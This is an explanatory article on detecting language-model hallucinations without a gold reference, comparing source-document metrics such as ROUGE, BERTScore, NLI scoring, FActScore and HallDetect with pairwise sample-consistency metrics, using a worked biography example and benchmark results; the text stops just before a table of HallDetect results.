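# Detecting Hallucinations Without a Gold Reference: Source-Document Metrics and Pairwise Sample Metrics

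## Hallucination, source documents and repeated samples

A hallucination is content generated by a language model that is either false or unsupported by the text it should be based on. Models write false statements as fluently as true ones, so the wording seldom reveals an error. Researchers have therefore devised metrics that automatically score a text for likely hallucinations. Reference-based metrics compare the text with a trusted document. Pairwise metrics compare it with other outputs for the same prompt, on the theory that a well-learned fact tends to stay the same across outputs while an invented detail varies. The main advantage of pairwise metrics is that they don't need a trusted document.

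### True to the world and true to a document

Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026), in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, distinguish factuality, which is consistency with world knowledge, from faithfulness, which is agreement with a particular source. A text can easily have one without the other. Suppose a newspaper reports that a bridge cost 40 million euros when it cost 60 million. A summary of the article that gives 40 million is faithful but false. An editor who had asked for that summary could fairly mark 60 million as an error, even though it is true, because it is unfaithful to the article.

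In practice, researchers often measure factuality by measuring faithfulness to a document. Kang, Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2024), in *Comparing Hallucination Detection Methods for Multilingual Generation*, describe hallucination as text that conflicts with established world knowledge, but they check each generated biography against the person's Wikipedia article. A program cannot compare a sentence with the world directly, so it has to use a document instead, and the quality of that document limits the reliability of the check.

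A claim can fail the check against a source document in two ways, because even an error-free document leaves most things out. A claim here is a single statement of fact taken from a longer text, which some researchers call an atomic fact. A verifiable hallucination is a claim that the source document contradicts, and an unverifiable hallucination is one that it neither supports nor contradicts. Kang and colleagues give an example from a generated biography of the footballer Alessandro Del Piero, in which one sentence covers his date and place of birth, his profession and his position on the field. Their annotators counted four claims in the sentence, including one that contradicted the Wikipedia article and one that the article neither supported nor contradicted. Other researchers, including Oukelmoun and colleagues, call these two types intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations.

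Calling an unverifiable claim a "hallucination" is harsh, because the claim may still be true. An encyclopedia article, for example, omits nearly everything that ever happened to its subject. Counting every unverifiable claim as an error will penalize some true statements, while ignoring them all will miss fabricated ones. More careful scoring doesn't remove this problem, because the document doesn't contain the information needed to settle the claim.

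### Gold references and samples

A gold reference text is a text, such as an encyclopedia article or an expert's answer, that an evaluator trusts as correct and uses to check an output. *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki, 2025) defines a reference as text that "can be considered to be correct", for instance because humans wrote or validated it. People decide which texts count as correct, and they can be mistaken. The source document is the particular document a metric checks an output against, such as the news article behind a summary or the Wikipedia page behind a biography. It serves as the gold reference text for that check.

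A sample is one output drawn at random from a model for a given prompt. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software uses these probabilities to pick one at random. The same prompt can therefore yield a different text each time. Kang and colleagues drew five biographies per prompt using nucleus sampling, a common setting that restricts each draw to the most likely tokens that together reach a chosen share of the probability, in their case 90%.

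For example, suppose that after "He was born in" a model assigns 60% to Turin, 35% to Milan and 5% to Rome. Turin and Milan together pass the 90% mark, so Rome drops out and Turin comes up about 63% of the time. Five samples would all have Turin only about one time in ten. If Turin had started with 95%, it would have passed the mark alone, and every sample would have it, whether or not it was the right city.

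### Why there is often nothing to check against

Cost is the most ordinary reason to do without references. Ito and colleagues point out that people have to write and verify them, and that many tasks need several for each item because the same information can be worded well in many ways. For some tasks, such as replying in a conversation, it isn't clear what a reference would look like. Their survey covers the quality of generated text in general, but references cost at least as much when the aim is to catch false statements.

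In other cases, no amount of money would provide a reference. An open research question has no settled answer. An event from this morning has no reliable account yet, and most people who have ever lived have no encyclopedia article. For private matters, a good record may exist in a medical file or a company's correspondence, but the person doing the checking may have no right to see it.

References are scarcer still when a study covers many languages. Kang and colleagues compared metrics across 19 languages, so they needed people with a Wikipedia article in every one, and they chose 500. People with articles in Thai, Hungarian and Persian as well as English are fairly well documented, so they probably differ from the obscure people for whom a checker would most need a method that works without a reference.

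All this would matter less if models reliably declined to answer when they didn't know, but leading models still often fail to. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, at its maximum effort setting, had a "hallucination rate" of 59% on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026).

The formula in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* divides the wrong answers by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and questions the model did not attempt, so the figure does not mean that 59% of the model's answers were wrong. A model that declined every question it could not get right would score zero on this measure. The test's overall score does not penalize declining either, so a wrong answer always scores worse than no answer.

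Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 11%. The test has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, so Carbon missed about 1,260 and gave wrong answers to roughly 140 of those, or under 5% of all questions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had a hallucination rate of 50%. Its overall score of 48, the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong, implies that it got about 65% right and 17% wrong. Opus answered more questions correctly than Carbon but also gave nearly four times as many wrong answers, because it abstained less often on the questions it couldn't answer correctly.

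Artificial Analysis can compute such rates because it has the correct answers. A metric that needs only further samples from the model is meant for people who ask it their own questions, since they usually don't have the correct answers.

### Two confusing terms

The literature uses "reference-free" in two senses. Oukelmoun and colleagues apply it to HallDetect, their system for detecting hallucinations, because it doesn't need a gold summary, which is a human-written answer used for comparison. HallDetect does need a source document, since it splits a response into claims and checks each one against passages of that document. Ito and colleagues make the same distinction. They call the article behind a summary "context" and use "reference" only for a text of the kind the system should have produced.

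Kang and colleagues use the word differently. Their reference-based setting compares a biography with a Wikipedia article, which nobody wrote as a model answer to the prompt. By that usage, HallDetect is a reference-based metric. This classification is more useful for anyone choosing a method, because a person without a trustworthy document can't use HallDetect.

The term "pairwise" is also ambiguous. Ito and colleagues explain that in the wider field of text evaluation, pairwise evaluation means ranking two outputs, as when a judge reads two translations of a sentence and picks the better one. Kang and colleagues use the term for a hallucination metric that compares one output with each of the other samples and averages the results, without picking a better output. The comparison is typically done with an NLI model (a classifier that labels a pair of texts as entailment, contradiction or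 neutral). If two samples give different birthplaces, the metric detects the disagreement but doesn't show which birthplace is right.

### A biography with four claims

A single invented example can illustrate the different metrics. Suppose a model receives the prompt "Write a short biography of the lighthouse engineer Inga Valsted" and returns the biography in the first row below, where letters mark its four claims. A checker also has a source page about Valsted and draws five more samples from the same model with the same prompt.

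| Text | Wording |
|---|---|
| Biography to be checked | Valsted was born in Aarhus (A). She died in Oslo (B). Her first lighthouse opened in 1931 (C). She played the cello (D). |
| Source page | Inga Valsted was a Danish engineer who designed lighthouses. She was born in Aarhus. Her first lighthouse opened in 1934. She died in Bergen. |
| Sample 1 | Valsted was born in Aarhus. Her first lighthouse opened in 1931. She died in Bergen. |
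| Sample 2 | Born in Aarhus, Valsted played the cello. Her first lighthouse opened in 1931. She died in Copenhagen. |
| Sample 3 | Valsted was born in Aarhus. Her first lighthouse opened in 1931. She died in Oslo. |
| Sample 4 | Valsted was born in Aarhus. She played the cello. Her first lighthouse opened in 1931. |
| Sample 5 | Valsted was born in Aarhus and died in Odense. Her first lighthouse opened in 1931. |

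Everything on the source page is correct. Claim A is true and appears in all five samples. Claim B is false, and only sample 3 repeats it; the other samples name three different cities or leave her death out. Claim B is therefore a confabulation, a wrong answer that changes from sample to sample. Claim C is also false, but it appears in all five samples, which makes it a repeated error, one that a model makes in all or nearly all of its samples. Claim D is true and appears in samples 2 and 4, but the source page doesn't mention a cello; suppose that only Valsted's private letters record it.

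### Measuring how well a metric works

Researchers test a metric by comparing its scores with human labels that mark each output as right or wrong. Suppose a detector gives each of six claims a suspicion score, where a higher score means the claim is more likely to be wrong. The two wrong claims score 0.9 and 0.4, and the four right claims score 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong claim gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen right claim. Two wrong claims and four right ones make eight pairs. The wrong claim at 0.9 scores higher than all four right claims, and the one at 0.4 scores higher than three of them, so the AUROC is 7/8, or about 0.88. A tie would count as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The curve plots the share of wrong claims the detector catches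 against the share of right claims it flags by mistake, as the threshold for flagging changes, and the area under it equals that probability.

AUC-PR is the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged claims that are wrong, so it measures how much a user can trust a flag. Recall is the share of wrong claims that are flagged. If the detector flags the same six claims in order, starting with the most suspect, the first flagged claim is wrong, so precision is 1. The second wrong claim is third in the order, where two of the three flags are correct, so precision is 0.67. A common way to compute the area is to average the precision at each wrong claim, which gives 0.83 here.

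AUROC and AUC-PR are close in this case, but they diverge when errors are rare. If there are ten copies of each right claim, so that 2 claims in 42 are wrong, the AUROC is still 0.88. But ten right claims with a score of 0.6 now rank above the second wrong one, so precision at that point falls to 2 in 12 and the AUC-PR drops to 0.58. The AUC-PR expected from guessing also drops, from 0.33 to about 0.05, because it equals the share of claims that are wrong. Interpreting an AUC-PR therefore requires knowing that share. A value of 0.75 is impressive if one output in twenty is wrong, but barely better than guessing if seven in ten are.

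Correlation serves a different purpose: it measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. Kang and colleagues use the Pearson correlation coefficient to compare pairwise scores with reference-based ones. For scores $x_i$ and $y_i$ with averages $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$, it is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2 \, \sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

and it runs from −1, where one score falls in a straight line as the other rises, to 1, where they rise together in a straight line. Say that three biographies get reference-based scores of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 and pairwise scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.7. The distances from the averages are −0.2, 0 and 0.2 for the reference-based scores and 0, −0.2 and 0.2 for the pairwise ones. The top of the fraction comes to 0.04 and the bottom to 0.08, so $r$ is 0.5. Both metrics put the third biography highest, but they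 disagree about the order of the other two.

A correlation between two metrics is weaker evidence than a comparison with human labels, because two metrics may agree either when both are accurate or when both make the same mistakes. The coefficient is also unaffected by a constant gap between the metrics. Adding 0.2 to every pairwise score would leave $r$ at 0.5, but a user who flags everything below a fixed score would flag fewer texts.

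## How a program decides whether one text supports another

Both kinds of metric depend on a comparator, a component that takes two texts and returns a score for how well one supports the other. To check the Valsted biography against the source page, a program gives the comparator the page and a sentence from the biography. For a pairwise metric, the program replaces the page with a sample. A comparator that misses wrong dates will therefore miss them with either kind of metric.

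### Counting shared words and names

The oldest comparators count the words that two texts share. ROUGE is a family of such measures for scoring summaries. ROUGE-1 precision is the share of the generated text's words that also appear in the comparison text, and ROUGE-1 recall is the share of the comparison text's words that also appear in the generated text. ROUGE-L instead uses the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed.

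The source page has the sentence "Her first lighthouse opened in 1934." The table compares it with the false sentence from the biography and with a true paraphrase.

| Generated sentence | Shared words | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her first lighthouse opened in 1931. (false) | her, first, lighthouse, opened, in | 5/6 = 0.83 | 5/6 = 0.83 |
| Valsted's earliest lighthouse began operating in 1934. (true) | lighthouse, in, 1934 | 3/7 = 0.43 | 3/6 = 0.50 |

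The false sentence has nearly twice the precision of the true one, because only one of its six words, the date, is wrong. ROUGE-L gives the same figures, since the shared words come in the same order. Kang and colleagues remove very common words before computing ROUGE-1, but without "her" and "in" the precision is still 0.75 for the false sentence and 0.33 for the true one.

Length also distorts these scores. The English biographies that Kang and colleagues compared with full Wikipedia articles had an average ROUGE-1 precision of 88% and a recall of 0.9%. A biography of about 80 tokens can't cover much of an article, so the recall is little help in detecting errors. The precision is high partly because a long article contains most of the words that a short biography might use, whether or not the biography's sentences are true.

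Named-entity overlap applies the same arithmetic to names, places and dates only. It catches the wrong year, because 1931 has no match on the source page. But it ignores how the entities relate to each other, so it misses the error in "Valsted was born in Bergen and died in Aarhus", which swaps the two places. The method also needs software that can recognize entities in the text's language, and the tagger that Kang and colleagues used covered only 13 of their 19 languages.

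### Comparing embeddings

BERTScore replaces exact matches with degrees of similarity. A neural network turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that reflects the token's meaning in context, so "first" and "earliest" come out close together. Huang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *FinNuE*, give the formula for a sentence $s$ with token embeddings $h_1, \dots, h_m$ and a sentence $\hat{s}$ with token embeddings $\hat{h}_1, \dots, \hat{h}_n$:

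$$\text{BERTScore}(s,\hat{s}) = \frac{\sum_i \delta_i \max_j \cos(h_i, \hat{h}_j)}{\sum_i \delta_i}$$

The score is the average similarity between each token in $s$ and its closest counterpart in $\hat{s}$. The optional weights $\delta_i$ can make rare words count for more.

This helps with paraphrases but not with numbers. Huang and colleagues found that "The company reported a 2% revenue increase" and the same sentence with 20% have a similarity score of 0.97. Revenue growth of 4% scored higher against 40% (0.976) than against 3.56% (0.964). They attribute this to tokenizers that break 3.56 into pieces, and to the matching step, which pairs 4 with 40 because they look alike.

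Their larger test, on thousands of sentences with altered numbers, measures whether the score falls as the numerical gap grows. A fact checker doesn't need that, since 1931 is wrong whether the lighthouse opened in 1934 or 1834. For detecting hallucinations, the bigger problem is that the scores barely change. *MedMeta* (2026), a benchmark in which models write the conclusions of medical meta-analyses, offers more direct evidence. Six models had average scores between 0.835 and 0.855 when they worked from the correct studies, and between 0.840 and 0.845 when they worked from negated versions.

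### Asking both texts the same question

A question-answering comparator turns the generated sentence into questions and answers them from each text. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) uses multiple-choice questions to compare a response with other samples. From the sentence about the lighthouse, one model might write "When did Valsted's first lighthouse open?" with the options 1928, 1931, 1934 and 1940. Another model picks 1931 when given the biography and 1934 when given the source page. In the simplest version, the score is the share of comparisons in which the answers differ.

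The method is unreliable when the comparison text doesn't contain the answer. The source page doesn't show which instrument Valsted played, but a model that must choose among four options will still pick one. Manakul and colleagues therefore add a model that estimates whether a question can be answered from a text, and they filter out the questions it rates as unanswerable. Each added model can make mistakes, and the method will miss a wrong date if no question covers it.

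### Scores from an NLI model

An NLI model takes a premise and a hypothesis and returns probabilities for entailment, contradiction and neutral that add up to 1. The order matters because "Valsted was born in Aarhus and died in Bergen" entails "Valsted was born in Aarhus", but the shorter sentence doesn't entail the longer one. In a hallucination metric, the comparison text is the premise and the generated sentence is the hypothesis.

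Kang and colleagues adapt SummaC, a method that splits both texts into sentences and scores every pair. Let $e_m$ and $c_m$ be the entailment and contradiction probabilities for a generated sentence when sentence $m$ of the comparison text is the premise. The four scores are

$$\text{ENT} = \max_m e_m \qquad \text{CON} = \max_m c_m$$

$$\text{DIFF} = \text{ENT} - \text{CON} \qquad \text{UNV} = 1 - \max(\text{ENT}, \text{CON})$$

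A low ENT, a high CON or a low DIFF points to a verifiable hallucination, and a high UNV points to an unverifiable one. The next table applies these metrics to three claims from the biography, using invented probabilities. Each cell in the upper rows gives entailment first and contradiction second.

| Premise | Born in Aarhus | Lighthouse in 1931 | Played the cello |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish engineer who designed lighthouses | 0.06 / 0.03 | 0.03 / 0.05 | 0.03 / 0.10 |
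| Born in Aarhus | 0.98 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 0.04 | 0.02 / 0.05 |
| First lighthouse opened in 1934 | 0.02 / 0.02 | 0.02 / 0.95 | 0.01 / 0.04 |
| Died in Bergen | 0.02 / 0.20 | 0.01 / 0.06 | 0.02 / 0.08 |
| ENT | 0.98 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| CON | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| DIFF | 0.78 | −0.92 | −0.07 |
| UNV | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

ENT is the same for the wrong date and the cello, so it can't distinguish a false claim from one the page doesn't mention, but CON and UNV can. The true birthplace has a CON of 0.20 only because the model partly confuses a place of death with a conflicting place of birth. Since CON keeps the highest value, a longer comparison text makes such errors more likely.

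Taking the maximum over single sentences also fails when the support for a claim is spread across several sentences. "A Danish engineer born in Aarhus died in Bergen" follows from the source page, but no single sentence on the page entails it. An accurate NLI model would label each pair neutral, so UNV would be wrongly high.

The NLI model also makes mistakes. The one that Kang and colleagues trained classified 85.4% of its validation pairs correctly, averaged over nine languages. They describe several kinds of sentences that are hard for such models. One generated biography called Michelle Bachelet the current president of Chile, while the article said she served from 2006 to 2010 and from 2014 to 2018. Spotting the error requires knowing what year it is. Another called Louis Pasteur the "Father of Modern Microbiology" where the article said "father of microbiology", and annotators could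 reasonably disagree about whether the article supports that.

### What happens without the neutral class

SelfCheckGPT's NLI version uses the whole sample as the premise and discards the neutral class. An NLI model first computes a raw score, or logit, for each class. With $z_e$ for entailment and $z_c$ for contradiction, Manakul and colleagues define

$$P(\text{contradict}) = \frac{e^{z_c}}{e^{z_e} + e^{z_c}}$$

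Dividing the top and bottom by $e^{z_c}$ gives

$$P(\text{contradict}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_c - z_e)}}$$

which is the logistic function of $z_c - z_e$. The score depends only on how far the contradiction logit exceeds the entailment logit. It is therefore closer to DIFF, with the sign reversed, than to CON, which takes no account of entailment beyond its effect on the contradiction probability.

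The formula and DIFF can give very different results when the premise is unrelated to the claim. In terms of probabilities, the formula is the ratio $c/(e+c)$, whereas DIFF is the difference $e-c$. For the cello claim and "Died in Bergen", $e$ is 0.02 and $c$ is 0.08. DIFF is therefore −0.06, which is close to zero, as it should be for two unrelated sentences. The ratio is 0.80, which looks like a strong contradiction.

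Lakshmi Narayanan, Narenkarthik and Naren Kumar (2026) ran into this problem on a large scale in *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs*. Their program scored each scientific claim against five sentences from a source. It added up the entailment and contradiction probabilities, weighted by each sentence's relevance, and divided each total by the sum of the two, leaving out the neutral probability. It answered "not enough evidence" only when both shares were between 0.48 and 0.52. Of the 1,025 claims that lacked enough evidence, the program labeled 447 as supported and 531 as contradicted. In 61.5% of these errors, more than 90% of the weighted probability was neutral.

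They had left out the neutral class so that four irrelevant sentences wouldn't outweigh one relevant sentence, which is a reasonable concern. But they chose the rule by testing on 166 claims that were all either supported or contradicted, so the trial couldn't show whether a rule would recognize missing evidence. SelfCheckGPT risks the same problem whenever a sample omits the fact being checked.

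### Asking a language model

A program can also ask a language model directly. Manakul and colleagues give the model the comparison text and the sentence, and ask whether the text supports the sentence. They score "yes" as 0, "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5. GPT-3's output was "yes" or "no" 98% of the time, though weaker models of that period couldn't do the task. A yes-or-no question doesn't distinguish claims the text contradicts from claims it doesn't mention, so the wrong date and the cello would both get a "no".

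Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues gave the language models "not enough evidence" as a third possible answer and told them to use only the supplied sentences. Three small open models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, recognized between 80% and 96% of the claims that lacked evidence, compared with 5% for the NLI program. A language model can also read all the sentences together and combine them, which the NLI program couldn't do.

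Such judges cost more to run, and their answers may depend on the wording of the prompt. In 2026 several companies released decision models as a cheaper alternative. A decision model writes no text. It returns one verdict from a fixed set, along with a probability for each verdict in the set.

### Comparators often disagree

Scores from these methods often disagree, which suggests that the methods don't all measure the same thing. Kang and colleagues generally found no correlation between word-based and NLI-based scores, even in the languages with the most training data. Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues found that their NLI program agreed with each language model on only 31% to 38% of claims, though much of the disagreement comes from how the program handles neutral sentences.

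*Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) made the broadest comparison, covering six sets of metrics, four datasets and 37 language models. Two of the datasets, Begin and HaluEval, have labels for hallucinated responses. The table gives weighted F1, which combines precision and recall for each of the two classes and averages the results, weighted by class size. Guessing gives a score between 0.50 and 0.56. The NLI classifier is Critic, trained on dialogue, and the question-answering method is Q². The paper calls its judge GPT-4, but the model was GPT-4o mini.

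| Dataset | NLI classifier | Model judge | BERTScore against the source | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Begin, CMU-Dog | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Begin, TopicalChat | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Begin, Wizard of Wikipedia | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| HaluEval, dialogue | 0.49 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| HaluEval, questions | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Average | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.57 |

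The model judge has the best average, mainly because it doesn't do badly on any dataset. Question answering is the best of the four methods on one dataset and worse than guessing on two others. BERTScore's 0.74 on TopicalChat is misleading, because a program that flagged every response would have done as well. With the threshold that gave it the highest F1, BERTScore labeled 3,804 of 3,805 responses as hallucinated, and about 82% of them were.

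For the other two datasets, Kulkarni and colleagues generated new responses with the 37 models and looked at how each metric changed with model size. The metrics sometimes gave opposite results. For example, when Google's Gemma models declined to answer, as they often did, their responses got low scores from BERTScore because they had little in common with the reference, but high scores from the judge and the NLI classifier because they contained no false claims.

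### How accurate the best comparators are

NLI models are reliable mainly when their probabilities are extreme. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) reports a test on 659 claims from the fact-checking dataset FEVER. The NLI model was right 98.5% of the time when its confidence was above 0.99, but only about 68% of the time when its confidence was between 0.90 and 0.95, well below what those values suggest. It settled about 40% of the claims by itself, and a language model handled the rest. Together they scored slightly higher than the language model alone (0.940 against 0.933).

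The main public test for checking a claim against a document is LLM-AggreFact, which combines eleven datasets with human labels. Its measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims that a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects. Guessing gives 50%. In mid-November 2026 the best published average across the datasets was 79.45%, from the decision model nimble-v4-max. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) report 79.51% for their own company's product, which combines three models. That score is statistically tied with nimble-v4-max's. Results vary widely by dataset. GauntletScore reached 91% on REVEAL, a set of reasoning steps, but only 60% on ExpertQA, where every leading system does about equally badly.

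Checkers with the same balanced accuracy can make very different mistakes. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, tested checkers on 2,675 responses that models had written from source documents. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Perplexity's decision model both scored 82.7%. GPT-6 Sol missed 5.9% of the hallucinated responses but flagged 28.8% of the clean ones, while Perplexity's model missed 31.5% and flagged 3.2%. Do Rosario and Atef (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, found a similar contrast on 495 claims from LLM-AggreFact. The decision model Jev and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored within a point of each other, but Jev accepted 23% of the unsupported claims and Astra 14%. A hospital checking discharge summaries would probably prefer false alarms to missed errors, but a newsroom with one fact checker might not be able to keep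 up with the false alarms.

Part of the apparent error comes from the labels. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) examined 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks, including all eleven in LLM-AggreFact, and found that 6.7% had wrong labels and 9.1% were ambiguous. Correcting or removing these examples raised the score of OpenAI's o1 from 72.7 to 85.4 on macro-F1, which weights both classes equally. MiniCheck, a small model trained for this task, rose only from 73.4 to 81.2 and dropped from second to fifth among nine models. The annotators reviewed only examples where at least one language model had disagreed with the label, so they could not catch wrong labels that every model agreed with. The corrected scores may be slightly too high, but a leaderboard average of 79% probably understates how good the best checkers are.

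Agreement is higher on other material. In *DocScope* (2026), a benchmark on long documents, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 matched human labels of factual consistency about 91% of the time. The human annotators agreed with one another only moderately, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.61, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

A comparator that works on one kind of text may not work on another. *MuninAI* (2026) reports that a small version of MiniCheck, tested on 120 responses, reached an AUROC of 0.95 on question answering but only 0.71 and 0.72 on the two other kinds of text. The choice of judge can also affect whether one model looks better than another. In the pilot study *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), a Claude Haiku judge found a small difference between two models in how often they added unsupported claims. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored the same responses, it found many more of these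 claims in both models, and the difference disappeared.

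## Scoring a text against a source document

A comparator judges one pair of texts at a time. To score a whole output, a reference-based metric goes through five steps:

1. Obtain a source document.
2. Split the output into sentences or claims.
3. Find the passages in the document that are relevant to each claim.
4. Run the comparator on each claim and its passages.
5. Combine the verdicts into a score or a decision.

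The Valsted biography is an easy case because its source page has only four sentences, so the program can compare every claim with the whole page. A good comparator will find that the page supports the birthplace (A), contradicts the place of death (B) and the opening date (C), and neither supports nor contradicts the claim about the cello (D). Most outputs are longer, and often there is no source document.

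### Where the document comes from

Some tasks come with a source document, such as the article to be summarized or the web pages a chatbot retrieves to answer a question. Any claim that the document doesn't support departs from the task, even if it is true. Unsupported claims are still common. Hobbs and Hinson cite a leaderboard from the company Vectara that tests how well models summarize supplied texts. In October 2026, the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had hallucination rates between 6.5% and 19.2% on it, while GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, had a rate of 5.6%.

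A model that recalls more facts isn't necessarily more faithful to a source document. In *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), Gemini 3 Pro scored higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro on factual questions answered from memory (76.4% against 63.2%) but lower on long answers that had to be based on a supplied document (69.0% against 74.2%).

When a model has written from memory, the checker has to find a document afterwards. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, did this for biographies, with Wikipedia as the source. For a response $y$ with a list of atomic facts $A_y$ and a knowledge source $C$, they define

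$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|} \sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{I}[C \text{ supports } a]$$

where $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the source supports the fact and 0 otherwise. The score is therefore the share of facts that Wikipedia supports, and a model's overall score is the average over the prompts it answers. It carries no penalty for declining to answer or for writing very little. Human annotators checked biographies of 183 people in this way, which gave ChatGPT a score of 58.3% and the search-based product PerplexityAI 71.5%.

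That work cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version, in which a language model reads retrieved Wikipedia passages and judges each fact true or false. ChatGPT scored its own biographies at 90.1% without the passages and 65.1% with them. A different combination of models came within half a point of the human score, but wrong acceptances and wrong rejections cancel out in that average, and ChatGPT was more accurate on individual facts.

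SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator) checks facts against the web instead of Wikipedia. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) describe its steps in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*. A language model splits the text into facts, rewrites each one so that it makes sense alone, and removes those irrelevant to the question. It then runs up to five rounds of Google searches for each remaining fact.

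Most of SAFE's successors try to do this with less searching. *ElementCheck* (2026) describes VeriFastScore, in which a small trained model extracts and verifies all the claims in roughly one pass over evidence the program has already collected. *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) goes further by grouping claims about the same person or event and running one search for each group. The table gives the paper's results on FaStFact-Bench, a set of long answers with human labels.

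| Method | Searches per text | Macro-F1 | Unsupported claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 35.9 | 64.6 | 47% |
| SAFE | 106.9 | 62.1 | 66% |
| VeriScore | 19.2 | 60.9 | 50% |
| FIRE | 37.7 | 69.3 | 48% |
| VeriFastScore | 15.6 | 65.0 | 36% |
| EAVer | 3.1 | 74.1 | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, no search | 0 | 72.2 | 42% |

The search counts are averages over this benchmark and a second one. The other figures cover only claims whose wording resembled a claim on the annotators' list, and for FActScore and FIRE the overlap was small. Even so, every method accepted more than a third of the unsupported claims.

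EAVer reduces searches partly by skipping them when the model's confidence in a whole group of claims is high. FaStFact, another successor, skips the search for any single claim with a confidence above 0.995. These verdicts come from the model's memory rather than a document, so both systems are only partly reference-based.

### Splitting the text into claims

A single label for a whole biography doesn't show whether it contains one mistake or ten. Labeling each sentence has the same problem, because sentences can also mix true and false claims. Min and colleagues found that 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts.

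Splitting a text also makes small errors easier to catch. GauntletScore, Hobbs and Hinson's commercial checker, examines the parts of a claim separately and accepts a contradiction only if two of its models agree. On a set of news articles with summaries of several sentences, it caught 33 of the 57 unsupported summaries, while one of its component models, checking each summary as a whole, caught 21. GauntletScore was right about 15 summaries that the single model got wrong. According to an analysis by AI agents that no person checked, eight of these improvements came from checking one sentence at a time.

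The drawback is more false alarms. On WiCE, a set of claims from Wikipedia, GauntletScore accepted only 71% of the supported claims, while the same component model accepted 88%. Many of the wrong rejections in a small sample involved fair paraphrases or trivial missing details. Some false alarms are hard to avoid. If a checker accepts each true claim 95% of the time and its mistakes are independent, a text with ten true claims will pass in full only about 60% of the time.

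Claims also lose their context when a program separates them. "She died in Oslo" can't be checked without a name, so SAFE rewrites its facts to restore the context. But a model may correct a claim while rewriting it, and the checker will then approve something the text never stated. HallDetect avoids this by telling its model to copy claims exactly, even if they look wrong. As a result, pronouns sometimes stay unresolved, which leads to false contradictions that Oukelmoun and colleagues call the system's main bottleneck.

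Capable language models may not need to split a text into atomic facts, as FActScore does, before checking it. In *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) used a benchmark of 1,405 summaries and asked four models to list everything in a summary that its source text didn't support. The models had an average F1 of 0.60 when they reasoned freely before writing the list, compared with 0.55 when they first split the summary into atomic facts.

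### HallDetect step by step

HallDetect combines the remaining steps and runs on a single consumer graphics card. A language model with 7 to 9 billion parameters first copies out up to ten claims, and any others go unchecked.

The program divides the document into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 parts, which gives at most 31 overlapping chunks. An NLI model compares every claim with every chunk, without first searching for relevant passages. Large chunks help when the support for a claim is spread over several sentences, and small ones help when a single sentence contradicts it. The claim's score $s_i$ is the highest entailment probability minus the highest contradiction probability, which is DIFF with chunks in place of sentences.

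For $n$ claims that all have positive scores, the hallucination score of the response is

$$\text{FED} = 1 - \sqrt[n]{s_1 s_2 \cdots s_n}$$

If any claim scores zero or less, FED is 1. HallDetect flags the response when FED is at least 0.5.

The formula is stricter than the rule Oukelmoun and colleagues describe, in which one confident contradiction flags the response. In their example, the source is an article about a transit plan, and the summary wrongly states that the mayor opposes it. That claim scores 0.18 − 0.86 = −0.68. The summary also mentions underground parking, which the article doesn't cover, and that claim scores 0.06 − 0.21 = −0.15. Either claim alone would flag the summary, even though the second has a contradiction probability of only 0.21.

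The cello claim has the same effect. It scores −0.07 with the probabilities used earlier, so HallDetect would give the maximum hallucination score to a biography containing only the two true claims, A and D. A tiny difference in one claim's score can also decide whether a response passes. If nine claims score 0.9 and the tenth scores 0.01, FED is 0.43 and the response passes, but if the tenth scores −0.01, FED is 1 and the response fails.

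Oukelmoun and colleagues tested HallDetect with three different models as the claim extractor. The table gives the lowest and highest results. The last column gives the same NLI model's results when it compares the whole response with the whole document.

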